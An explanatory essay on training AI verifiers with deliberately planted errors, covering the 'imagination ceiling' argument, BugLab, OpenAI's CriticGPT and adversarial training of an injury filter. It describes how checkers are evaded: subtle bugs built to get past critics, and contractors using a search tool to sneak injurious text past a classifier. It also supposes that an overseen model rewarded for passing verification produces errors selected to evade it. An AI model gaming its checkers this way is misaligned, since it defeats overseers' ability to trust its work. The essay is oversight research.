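# Planted errors and the limits of the model that plants them

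## How planted errors train a model to find errors

One way to teach a language model to check work is to plant errors in correct work and reward the model for finding them. A *perturber*, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, takes a correct solution, program or summary and introduces an error in one place. The *verifier* is the model that learns to find the error. Developers want verifiers to check the work of an *overseen model* when that work has become too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. The overseen model may be more capable than both the perturber and the verifier. The main doubt about how far the method can go is a suspected *imagination ceiling*, the claim that a perturber can plant only errors it can conceive of.

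### Why checking gets harder

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. This works only as far as the ratings are right. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) used a chart to show that the difficulty of what AI can do rises with progress, while the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate does not. His example was a model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs scattered through it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and they plan to use AI to help oversee very capable systems.

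The hope is that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it when shown the line and an input that triggers it, which a verifier would provide.

But verifiers have the same difficulty as people. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B had a *miss rate* (the share of errors that a verifier fails to find) of 32% on wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% on those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Case studies suggested that weak models contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while a strong model overlooks a case early on and then reasons consistently from the oversight, so that everything after it looks fine. All fifteen models are old, and none had special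 training as a checker, so the direction of the change matters more than the percentages.

### Why natural errors make poor training data

*Natural errors*, the ones a model or person makes while trying to do the task well, are the obvious choice for training a verifier because they are what it will have to find. But nobody knows where they all are. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents datasets of expert-checked flaws, notes that accurate error labels for long reasoning are expensive and slow to produce.

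Paying people to look for flaws doesn't fully solve this either. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labelers at OpenAI to look for flaws in model-written summaries. The labelers found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries when working alone, and in 78% when shown a model's suggested criticisms. Some of the extra criticisms were nit-picking, but many summaries evidently had flaws that a careful person working alone would miss.

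Such gaps in the labels harm training because a verifier loses reward when it points to a real flaw that the labelers missed. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, since people miss the errors that are hard to see, which are the ones a verifier is meant to catch.

A *planted error* avoids this because whoever plants it can record where it is and what is wrong at the time. That record serves as the label, so nobody has to search for the error afterwards.

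### The rules of the game

Suppose a coat costs 80 euros. The shop raises the price by 25% and then takes 20% off. What does the coat cost now? The game starts from a correct solution:

1. The coat costs 80 euros.
2. After the rise it costs 80 × 1.25 = 100 euros.
3. The discount is 20% of 100, which is 20 euros.
4. The coat now costs 100 − 20 = 80 euros.

The perturber rewrites line 3 as "The discount is 20% of 80, which is 16 euros" and line 4 as "The coat now costs 100 − 16 = 84 euros". The arithmetic in every line is right, and the only mistake is calculating the discount on the wrong price. If the perturber had left line 4 alone, a verifier could have noticed the mismatch between 16 and 20 without understanding percentages.

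The next step is to check that the edit is a real error. Here that is easy, since the right answer is 80 and the new one is 84. The check matters because many edits are harmless. For example, writing "a fifth of 100" in line 3 would change the text but leave the solution correct. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) reports this problem in BugLab, an early version of the game for Python code. Python's `find` function returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number, so the tests `== -1` and `<= -1` do the same thing. BugLab still counted a switch between them as a bug, and its verifier learned to "repair" correct code.

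The verifier then reads the problem with either the original or the altered solution, without a label to show which. It answers "no error", or it names a line and explains the fault. Reward schemes vary from paper to paper. A simple one looks like this:

| Version shown | Verifier's answer | Verifier earns | Perturber earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered | Line 3 takes the discount from the wrong price | 1 | 0 |
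| Altered | Line 2 is wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Altered | No error | 0 | 1 |
| Original | No error | 1 | 0 |
| Original | Any error | 0 | 0 |
| None, because the edit failed the check | None | 0 | 0 |

The verifier has to name the fault because a bare verdict of "wrong" would be right half the time by luck. Saunders and colleagues also found that, on summaries, their models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at describing the fault, and rewarding verdicts alone would not close that gap.

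The point for passing the original keeps false alarms down. Suppose that, given the verifier's evidence, the solution contains an error with probability *q*, and that if it does, the verifier has picked out the right one with probability *r*. Reporting earns *qr* on average and passing earns 1 − *q*, so reporting is the better choice only when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* at 0.8, that threshold is about 56%. Without the point for passing, reporting something would always be the better choice. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes how this leads a model that maximises the number of errors it catches to propose imaginary and trivial ones too. Its remedy is a second model trained to separate substantial errors from the rest. Which errors count as substantial depends on the job, since a slip that is acceptable in a proof sketch can cause an accident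 in a production system.

The perturber's column matters only when the perturber learns too. A person or a fixed script can plant errors all day without earning anything. In *co-training*, perturber and verifier train in turn or together, each with a reward for beating the other. BugLab worked this way. Its goal was a verifier with settings θ that does as well as possible against the hardest edit available:

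$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{e}\; L_\theta(s,e)\Big]$$

Here *s* is a piece of code, *e* is an edit to it, and *L* measures how badly the verifier does at locating and undoing that edit. Even a short function in the BugLab paper allows 63 edits. Trying every edit on every piece of code would take too long, so the perturber learns to guess which edits will be hard for the verifier. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) uses a more elaborate scheme, in which the perturber earns its main reward for a misleading answer and an extra one when the error is hard to diagnose and correct. A third model attempts the correction using the verifier's diagnosis, and the result affects the rewards of both the perturber and the verifier.

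Co-training makes the reality check essential. Without that check, the perturber's best strategy would be to make harmless edits, because the verifier would have no errors to find.

### Trials with perturbed answers

In AI oversight research, planted errors began as a way to measure whether a given kind of AI assistance helps people evaluate difficult work. Leike presented the method in the 2023 talk as a randomized controlled trial with perturbed answers, credited it to his colleague William Saunders, and told the audience that if they took away one idea, it should be this one. A good test needs real tasks that are hard for people and have known answers, but few such tasks exist. The experimenter therefore takes a real question and answer, makes the answer worse on purpose, and shows each evaluator either the original or the worsened version at random. Some evaluators get assistance and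 others don't, and the experimenter counts how often each group finds the flaw.

Saunders and his co-authors had already run an experiment of this sort for their 2022 paper. Labelers wrote an honest summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and then a misleading one. The flaw in the misleading summary was supposed to be clearly wrong but take readers a long time to find. The summary might contradict a detail buried in the text or leave out something important. The labelers also wrote down the flaw they had in mind. Other labelers then looked for problems, and half of them were given eight criticisms from a model to help.

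Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the labelers' other criticisms were fair, and accepted 73% of those made without help and 71% of those made with it. This is evidence that assisted labelers did not simply agree with whatever the model suggested. The rise from 54% to 78% on the model's own summaries can't rule out such agreement, because nobody knew what flaws those summaries contained. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws in a task that takes about ten minutes.

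A listener who saw the chart of these results asked Leike whether the planted flaws were less subtle than the ones in the AI's own summaries. Leike acknowledged that the comparison was unclear, because people may plant flaws that are not hard to find.

BugLab's results suggest the worry is serious. Its best verifier handled 70.3% of cases correctly in a test with randomly planted bugs, and 26.4% in a test with 2,374 real bugs from public Python projects. BugLab's perturber worked with a few *error families*, groups of errors of one kind: a wrong variable, swapped arguments, a wrong operator or a wrong constant. For the second test, Allamanis and colleagues kept only real bugs that the same edits could produce. So *coverage*, the share of natural errors in the overseen work that the perturber could also have produced, was complete by design, and the success rate still fell by more than half.

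One likely reason is that programmers catch the easy bugs before they publish their code, which leaves the harder ones for the test. Swapped arguments were also overrepresented, making up 24% of the bugs the trained perturber planted but 12% of the real ones. None of this measures *transfer*, which is success at finding errors from families absent from training.

Another listener at the talk said that an edit may disturb the style or statistics of a text, so a checker could learn to recognise that somebody has edited it without understanding what is wrong. In the coat example, the perturber might write "which is" where the original solutions use an equals sign. Leike agreed, and added that the risk grows when the assistant resembles the perturber, because the assistant may recognise the kind of text a model produces when asked to insert a flaw. He thought such cues could be difficult to remove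 and said it was an open question how much they would matter in practice.

One countermeasure is to make harmless edits too, so that traces of editing no longer reveal the planted errors. BugLab did something similar to improve generalisation, renaming variables, deleting comments and turning `a < b` into `b > a`. On real bugs, this raised the success rate of one verifier design from 24.2% to 26.4% and lowered that of another from 24.0% to 23.2%. These results are weak evidence either way.

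### Training and measuring are different uses

The summary experiment used planted flaws only for measurement. The model that wrote the criticisms learned by imitating people's criticisms of model-generated answers, so it trained on natural errors, whereas BugLab trained on planted ones. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) calls such edits "tampers" and describes OpenAI using them for both measurement and training. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a bug-finding model, on bugs that people had inserted.

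Leike points out that a tampered answer is most likely worse than the original, however good or bad the original was. That is enough for measuring whether people find a particular flaw, but often not for training a verifier. The original may contain a natural error, and a verifier that reports it loses the point it would have earned for answering "no error". Training therefore works best where someone can establish that the original is correct, as with mathematics problems that have known answers or programs that come with good tests.

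Leike warned against training a critic on one batch of planted errors and testing it on another from the same source. He was discussing OpenAI's own results, in which the trained critic missed far fewer bugs than before. He said a critic will of course do well on such a test, because the test bugs come from the same distribution as the training bugs.

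## The argument that a perturber cannot plant what it cannot conceive

A verifier that finds more bugs from its training source may still miss bugs of other kinds, and those matter most to a developer who wants to check very capable models. The imagination ceiling rests on an argument that planting more errors will not solve this:

1. A perturber plants only errors it can conceive of.
2. An overseen model that is more capable than the perturber makes some errors that the perturber cannot conceive of.
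3. A verifier reliably finds only the kinds of error it trained on.

Therefore, training on planted errors leaves the verifier unreliable on some of the overseen model's errors.

Using a stronger perturber, perhaps a copy of the overseen model, removes the capability gap that premise 2 depends on. Co-training challenges premise 1, because a perturber rewarded for errors the verifier misses may find errors it would not have thought of at the start. Premise 1 also fails if errors can arise without being designed, through random damage or a model's accidental mistakes. If transfer occurs, premise 3 is false, and it hardly matters whether the other two are true.

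The argument also depends on how finely one describes an error. A strong model's solution may be too hard for the perturber and still contain a mistake that any mathematics teacher could name, such as overlooking a case, as in the solutions that Zhou and colleagues studied. Premise 2 is easiest to believe about the details of errors, but premise 3 is about kinds of error. The conclusion follows only if some of the errors the perturber cannot conceive are also new in kind, or if their details hide them so well that knowing the kind does not help.

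### Four meanings of "conceive"

Premise 1 sounds obvious partly because "conceive" can mean four things: naming a kind of error, building an instance of it on purpose, recognising one when shown it, or committing the error by accident while trying to do the task well.

A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Yet models that had defined a concept correctly still misclassified more than a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and as often when asked how to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The editing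 task is close to a perturber's job. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models probably fail less often.

An adversary can sometimes describe an input clearly without being able to construct it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored at the time. The post develops a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which the adversary only has to describe a dangerous situation and an overseer judges how the model would behave in it. A description is not enough for planting errors, because the verifier trains on actual flawed work.

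An error can also arise without any understanding. Suppose a script replaces one number in the solution to the coat problem with another number from the problem, then recalculates everything after it. If it replaces the 100 in "20% of 100", the options are 80, 25 and 20, and choosing 80 produces the error of taking the discount on the wrong price. The script has no rules about percentages and cannot name the error or recognise it afterwards, but comparing the final price with the known answer shows that the edit made the solution's answer wrong.

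Premise 1 is therefore false if "conceive" means "name or recognise". If it means "build on purpose", the premise is true of a perturber that designs every error but false of the script. If it means "commit by accident", the premise is trivially true of a perturber that collects its own natural errors but again false of the script.

The limits on the errors a model can plant also differ from the limits on the errors it makes. A weak model makes many errors that it could not describe and may not recognise even when shown. But it may never get far enough into a difficult task to make the errors that arise only there, just as someone who cannot begin a proof in algebraic geometry will not make a subtle mistake late in it.

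A computer can try the 63 edits to BugLab's short function one by one, but there are up to about 40,000 ways to choose three of them and 68 million ways to choose six. Random edits will therefore rarely produce an error that needs several changes to fit together, such as a false assumption that the rest of a program respects. Software testers hope this matters little because, under their coupling hypothesis, tests that catch simple faults also catch most complicated ones.

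### How much the ceiling would cost

The damage depends on how many errors the perturber cannot produce and on how the verifier copes with them. The following formula is bookkeeping made up for this purpose, not a published result:

$$\text{miss rate} = c\,m_1 + (1-c)\,m_2$$

Here *c* is coverage, and the verifier's miss rate is *m*₁ on the covered natural errors and *m*₂ on the rest.

Suppose that *c* is 0.8, *m*₁ is 0.10 and *m*₂ is 0.70. Out of 100 natural errors, the perturber could have produced 80, and the verifier misses 8 of them. It misses 14 of the other 20, which makes 22 in all. Changing one number at a time gives:

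| Change | *c* | *m*₁ | *m*₂ | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| The perturber covers more errors | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| The verifier improves on covered errors | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| The verifier improves on uncovered errors | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Even a verifier that found every covered error would miss 14 in 100 errors if nothing else changed. On the strictest reading of premise 3, *m*₂ is 1 and the miss rate cannot fall below 1 − *c*. If training transfers so well that *m*₂ equals *m*₁, coverage has no effect on the miss rate. Coverage may shrink as the overseen model gets more capable. If it fell to 0.4 while the verifier's two miss rates stayed at 0.10 and 0.70, the total miss rate would rise to 0.46.

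In practice these numbers are hard to get. *m*₁ concerns natural errors, so a test on planted ones does not measure it. BugLab's verifier, for example, did far worse on real bugs than on planted ones even though *c* was 1. Researchers can measure coverage directly only where they can match errors exactly, as *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) does for slips in multiplication. Estimating *m*₂ requires natural errors found by other means, and people are likely to have missed the hardest ones.

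The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the uncovered errors do more damage, a miss rate of 0.22 makes the verifier look better than it is.

Using the verifier also changes the mix of errors. If developers correct everything it catches in the first example, 22 errors remain, and the perturber could have produced only 8 of them, so coverage falls from 80% to 36%. Running the same verifier again would be much less useful than the original figures suggest. Training the overseen model to avoid whatever the verifier catches would shift the mix in the same direction.

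### Unpredictable strategies and unpredictable errors

Premise 2 resembles an older idea about agents smarter than the people watching them. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves, but they still knew it would try to win. The article rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

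Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a beginner, though the beginner can be sure that the program will not knock the board over. Yudkowsky also describes a stronger version, in which people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone from the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but could not make sense of a sketch of an air conditioner without further facts about how it works. In the stronger case, a perturber might not understand why a step is right or wrong even when shown it.

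These examples are about successful strategies, but premise 2 is about errors. Someone who cannot predict a chess champion's best moves may still understand the champion's blunders, because a champion may leave a piece undefended, as beginners do.

Errors that survive because they look convincing are different, and a thought experiment from Arbital helps explain them. RandomBlue is an imaginary chess player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. On any single turn, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves. But a surprising move from Deep Blue should worry its opponent, because Deep Blue has probably found a strong move, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably bad.

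An honest slip is like a move by RandomBlue because nothing selected it for its effect. But if training has rewarded the overseen model for getting work past a verifier, its remaining errors are more like Deep Blue's moves. Premise 2 is more plausible for these errors than for honest slips.

Yudkowsky points out that even a less competent system can surprise people if it searches among options they find hard to think about. This somewhat weakens the case for stronger perturbers. A perturber that matches the overseen model in overall ability may still have different blind spots, so a copy of the overseen model would be a safer choice in this respect.

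Yudkowsky makes an exception for narrow domains that people can search completely. No player, however intelligent, can beat someone who knows basic noughts and crosses strategy. In a domain that small, a perturber could list every possible error, so it would not have to imagine any.

### What learning theory guarantees

Premise 3 concerns a verifier that trains on one sort of material and then works on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) study this problem in general in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and is then used for a new user. They call the training material the source and the material the filter is then used on the target. For a verifier, the source is work with and without planted errors, and the target is the overseen model's own work.

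Their main result applies to a verifier *h* that only answers whether a piece of work contains an error. Leaving aside a term for the limited number of samples, it is:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

The two ε terms are the shares of wrong answers on the target, *T*, and on the source, *S*. The set 𝓗 contains the verifiers that training could choose from. The divergence *d* is twice the largest gap between how often any two of them disagree on the source and how often the same two disagree on the target. The term λ is the lowest combined source and target error that a single verifier in 𝓗 can achieve.

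To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the verifier that achieves λ. Wherever *h* is wrong on the target, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most *d*/2 higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if a verifier is wrong on 5% of the source, *d*/2 is 0.15 and λ is 0.02, it is wrong on at most 22% of the target.

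This does not prove premise 3, because the bound is only an upper limit on the verifier's error. When the divergence is large, the bound no longer guarantees that the verifier will do well, but it still may. Ben-David and colleagues draw a negative conclusion only when λ is large, meaning that no verifier in the set does well on both kinds of material. In that case, they conclude, we cannot expect to get a good verifier by training on the source alone. This could happen if the overseen model's errors were too difficult for any verifier of the chosen size, and more imaginative planted errors would not help.

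The bound also has limited practical use for large models. The term left out above grows with the flexibility of the set of verifiers, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of examples the set can label in every possible way). With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabeled samples from each side, that term alone is about 0.68 at 95% confidence. And the bound limits how often the verifier is wrong overall, not the share of errors it misses. If 5% of the overseen model's solutions contain an error, a verifier that always answers "no error" is wrong only 5% of the time but misses every error.

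Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing where the natural errors are, by training a classifier to tell source from target. But the classifier might succeed by spotting traces of editing, which reveal little about whether the verifier will fail. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, show that such a measure can mislead. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of bears and big cats, and a network could distinguish the generated pictures from the photographs almost perfectly. Yet when they trained 90 other networks on generated pictures alone, those with fewer errors on generated pictures also tended to have fewer errors on photographs. For one generator, the correlation accounted for 92% of the variation.

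The theory in the same paper is much less reassuring. Odunlami and colleagues divide the error on real data into parts covered and not covered by the synthetic data, much as the formula for the miss rate does. They prove that a sufficiently flexible set of classifiers contains one that is nearly perfect on the synthetic data and nearly as bad as possible on the uncovered part. More synthetic data cannot rule out this classifier, because it fails only on cases that such data never include. To show that these classifiers exist in practice, they trained networks on correctly labeled generated pictures and wrongly labeled photographs. One had an error rate of 99.25% on photographs and at most 0.5% on generated pictures.

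Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, so the 90 networks are better evidence of what usually happens. But the generated pictures were made from captions of the photographs and showed the same kinds of animals. The difference between them was closer to one of style than to a new kind of error.

Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the true answer and the classifier's score both change gradually between similar examples. The classifier then does well on real examples that are close enough to synthetic ones it gets right. This assumption suits photographs better than proofs or programs, where changing `<` to `<=` can introduce a bug.

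*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers of step-by-step reasoning. In its simplest setting, the verifier learns from correct and faulty solutions with the first faulty step marked. If one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect, about 1,840 such solutions are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a verifier that is wrong at most 1% of the time. The guarantee covers only solutions from the same distribution as the training solutions. If the verifier reports that step 5 is wrong, a model may rewrite that step and try again, and the guarantee does not cover the new solution because it no longer comes from that distribution.

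To get a stronger guarantee, Balcan and colleagues replace the sample of errors with a complete list. They assume that each training problem has only a few correct solutions, all of them available, and that the number of possible reasoning steps is finite. At each point in a correct solution, every possible step that does not continue a correct solution becomes an example of an error. Every faulty solution must depart from the correct ones at some step, and the list contains every such step. Trained on the same number of problems as before, the verifier accepts no faulty solutions on most new problems of the same sort, even if the solutions come from a far more capable model.

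The ceiling disappears when a perturber can enumerate errors, as Yudkowsky's exception for narrow domains suggests. Natural language is far from such a domain, since a step of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible forms. The method would also mark a valid but unlisted solution as faulty. When problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them at random, the amount of training data needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers rather than its logarithm.

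### The coverage condition in adversarial training

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had already stated a similar condition for their own method in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt, using injurious passages that people had written to get past it. They write in the introduction that the method's success depends on attacks that "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs".

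Contractors first wrote attacks by hand, and the language model GPT-3 then paraphrased them. Later, the contractors used a tool that suggested replacement words and ranked them by how much each would lower the filter's injury score. With this tool, a successful attack took 13 minutes on average against the original filter and 26 minutes against the fully trained one. Without it, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. Training made these kinds of attack harder, but it made no visible difference on ordinary story continuations, where every version of the filter missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages.

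The tool gives another reason to doubt premise 1. It searched over possible edits, so a contractor did not have to think of a clever replacement. The contractor only had to judge whether somebody in the story still got hurt, which kept the example valid.

In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview about the project, Ziegler was sceptical about replacing the people with a model. He argued that an adversary which starts from the same base model as the classifier, without much additional data, should not be able to defeat it reliably. If the adversary could identify which passages were still injurious, he reasoned, the developers should have used it as the classifier. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that an adversary's attempts also lead people to label new and useful examples, and Ziegler agreed that this could help. A perturber that starts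 from correct work has an advantage over the adversary Ziegler described. It has a record of what it changed, and a test or known answer can confirm the damage, so it does not have to be better than the verifier at detecting errors.

Ziegler also said that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and had probably left parts of the space unexplored. When the researchers attacked the filter with the same tool, they used different strategies and got more blatant injuries past it. The contractors could almost certainly have imagined such injuries, but they had probably kept to strategies that worked. If so, they tried far less than they could conceive.

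## Bugs planted by people to train CriticGPT

To train OpenAI's CriticGPT, contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, a job much like the one in Ziegler's project. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT on both planted and natural bugs, so their study bears mainly on premise 3. Because CriticGPT and the ChatGPT of the time both belonged to the GPT-4 family, the study can't show what happens when the overseen model is far more capable than the verifier.

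### How the contractors worked

The contractors started from real requests that ChatGPT had answered mostly with Python code, and edited the code to add a subtle bug. In the paper's example, a function should return *n* separate empty lists, which the correct version creates with `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`. The contractor changes this to `[ [] ] * n`, which makes one list and refers to it *n* times. With *n* at 3, both versions print as three empty lists. The difference shows only when a later line adds an item to one of the lists. If that line adds a 5 to the first list, the altered version has a 5 in all three.

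The contractor then explained the bug in writing, as if reporting it in a code review, and had a model critic review the altered code three times. If all three critiques found the bug, the contractor was supposed to make it trickier. This filter was lenient, since a bug that the critic finds 80% of the time still gets through in about half of cases (the chance of three finds in a row is 0.8³, or 51%). OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for the researchers. The process resembled a slow, manual form of co-training, because OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection and much of the data came from attempts to get bugs past an early CriticGPT.

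Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own explanation. The contractor recorded whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, complained about trivia or invented a problem, and rated its overall quality. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. So the planted bug affected the reward only by helping the contractor judge the critiques. A critique could also score higher by being shorter or avoiding a false claim, whereas the verifier in the coat example earns its point by naming the right line.

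McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of their training data came from planted bugs. Their token counts imply about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones, so the critic was also trained on a good deal of code with only natural errors or none.

The finished CriticGPT runs a search when it reviews an answer. The search samples 28 critiques, repeatedly forcing the model to quote another passage and comment on it. It then chooses among the critiques using the reward model's score and the number of passages quoted. The researchers also tested the critic without this search.

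### What carried over to natural bugs

The natural bugs in the test came from ChatGPT answers in which a rater had already pointed out a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these answers to critiques by other contractors in 62.8% of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time, but Leike's warning about testing on the training source applies to that result because CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs.

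CriticGPT was preferred to ordinary ChatGPT in 62.7% of comparisons on natural bugs, but a preference doesn't show how many bugs each model found. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), attributes the preference partly to fewer trivial complaints and invented problems. Better evidence comes from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers trained for roughly as long as CriticGPT. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search had higher *recall* (the share of real bugs it found) and higher *precision* (the share of its complaints that were right) than this version. So CriticGPT's training, which relied heavily on planted bugs, helped with natural ones.

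It is less clear why the planted bugs helped. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4. They suspect this is because contractors who don't know where a bug is disagree more about which critique is better, which gives the reward model less reliable rankings to learn from. If so, the planted bugs helped largely by making people better judges of critiques, and the critic may have learned little from the particular kinds of bug that the contractors chose.

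OpenAI also ran the critic without search on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. Contractors confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

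These percentages have different bases, because the 24% excludes answers in which the critic reported nothing. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, confirmed problems would have appeared in 6% of all answers, no more than a second rater found unaided. Some confirmations may also be wrong, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing invented problems. Still, the critic's reports were a useful guide to where people should look, even on tasks unlike those it trained on. A critic without the special training might also have been a useful guide, but the study does not compare the two on these answers.

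To test whether a critic might react to traces of editing, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify code as altered or not. Small classifiers struggled and larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they were not relying only on the cues the classifier used.

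### The errors CriticGPT learned to omit

An appendix to the paper contains the clearest sign of an imagination ceiling. The critic without search did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

This is worse than a failure to transfer, because it suggests that training made the critic less likely to report some errors. The formula for the miss rate shows that this could cancel out the gain on covered errors. At the earlier starting point, coverage was 0.8, and the miss rates were 0.10 on covered errors and 0.70 on the rest. If training lowers the first rate to 0.05 but raises the second to 0.90, the total miss rate stays at 0.22, though a test on planted bugs would show only the improvement.

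The omitted types were rare among the planted bugs, but they may not have been absent. Contractors could presumably have planted more of them, so the result supports premise 3 but is little evidence for or against premise 1. The task may have led contractors to plant other types, since OpenAI wanted subtle bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural ones in the test.

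Selection explains part of that difference, because a person had already caught every natural bug in the test. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) avoided this by using simulation to confirm bugs in hardware designs. Twelve language models without special training reviewed two versions of each of 42 designs. One version had a real bug, usually from a code-writing model, and the other had one mechanically planted change. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap for software. The reviewers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 92% when only real bugs counted. Mechanical changes are cruder than the contractors' bugs, so neither result shows how CriticGPT would do on natural bugs that every rater had missed.

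CriticGPT's omissions could also come from caution. OpenAI told contractors to favour accurate and concise critiques, and a comment on a rarely planted type of error would seldom have matched the bug the contractor had in mind. A critic trained on the contractors' rankings may not mention an error it can recognise. McAleese and colleagues say the version without search was more conservative, with lower recall but higher precision. The search draws more comments from the same model without retraining it, and it improved results on both natural and planted bugs.

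*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives another reason to take this explanation seriously. Dong had a language model review programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Adding one instruction to find what the visible tests do not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct programs may also have risen, by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, so some of the extra catches could be luck. Even so, a reviewer's failure to flag an error is evidently poor proof that it cannot detect the error.

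Caution alone would not explain why the critic omitted the types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It must have learned from those bugs which types to report. It is unclear whether the critic lost the ability to recognise the other types or only became less likely to mention them. If it can still recognise them, a different threshold or a direct question might get it to report them, but otherwise it would need training on new kinds of error. McAleese and colleagues do not name the omitted types or test the critic on them separately.

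The result for competition programming was more clearly negative. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult problem, one passing and one failing, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. OpenAI had sampled ChatGPT many times to find passing solutions to such hard problems, while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in computation caused the result. The result is a warning about overseeing models that can use more computation than their checkers, but it does not show that the bugs belonged to unfamiliar families.

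### Training a model to plant the bugs

McAleese and colleagues name the difference between planted and natural bugs as a key limitation. To address this, they propose training models to plant the bugs, since a model's bugs might be closer to the mistakes an assistant usually makes.

Asking a model for a bug often gives poor results. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, a 2026 paper on planting bugs for tests of repair, describes models that added a comment marking the bug. Its solution was to train a model on pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people, with the changed lines as the output. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a bug planter on real repairs in reverse. At the planting stage, one model describes the change and another makes it without being told that it is meant to cause a bug. Both methods rely on mistakes that people have already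 found and fixed.

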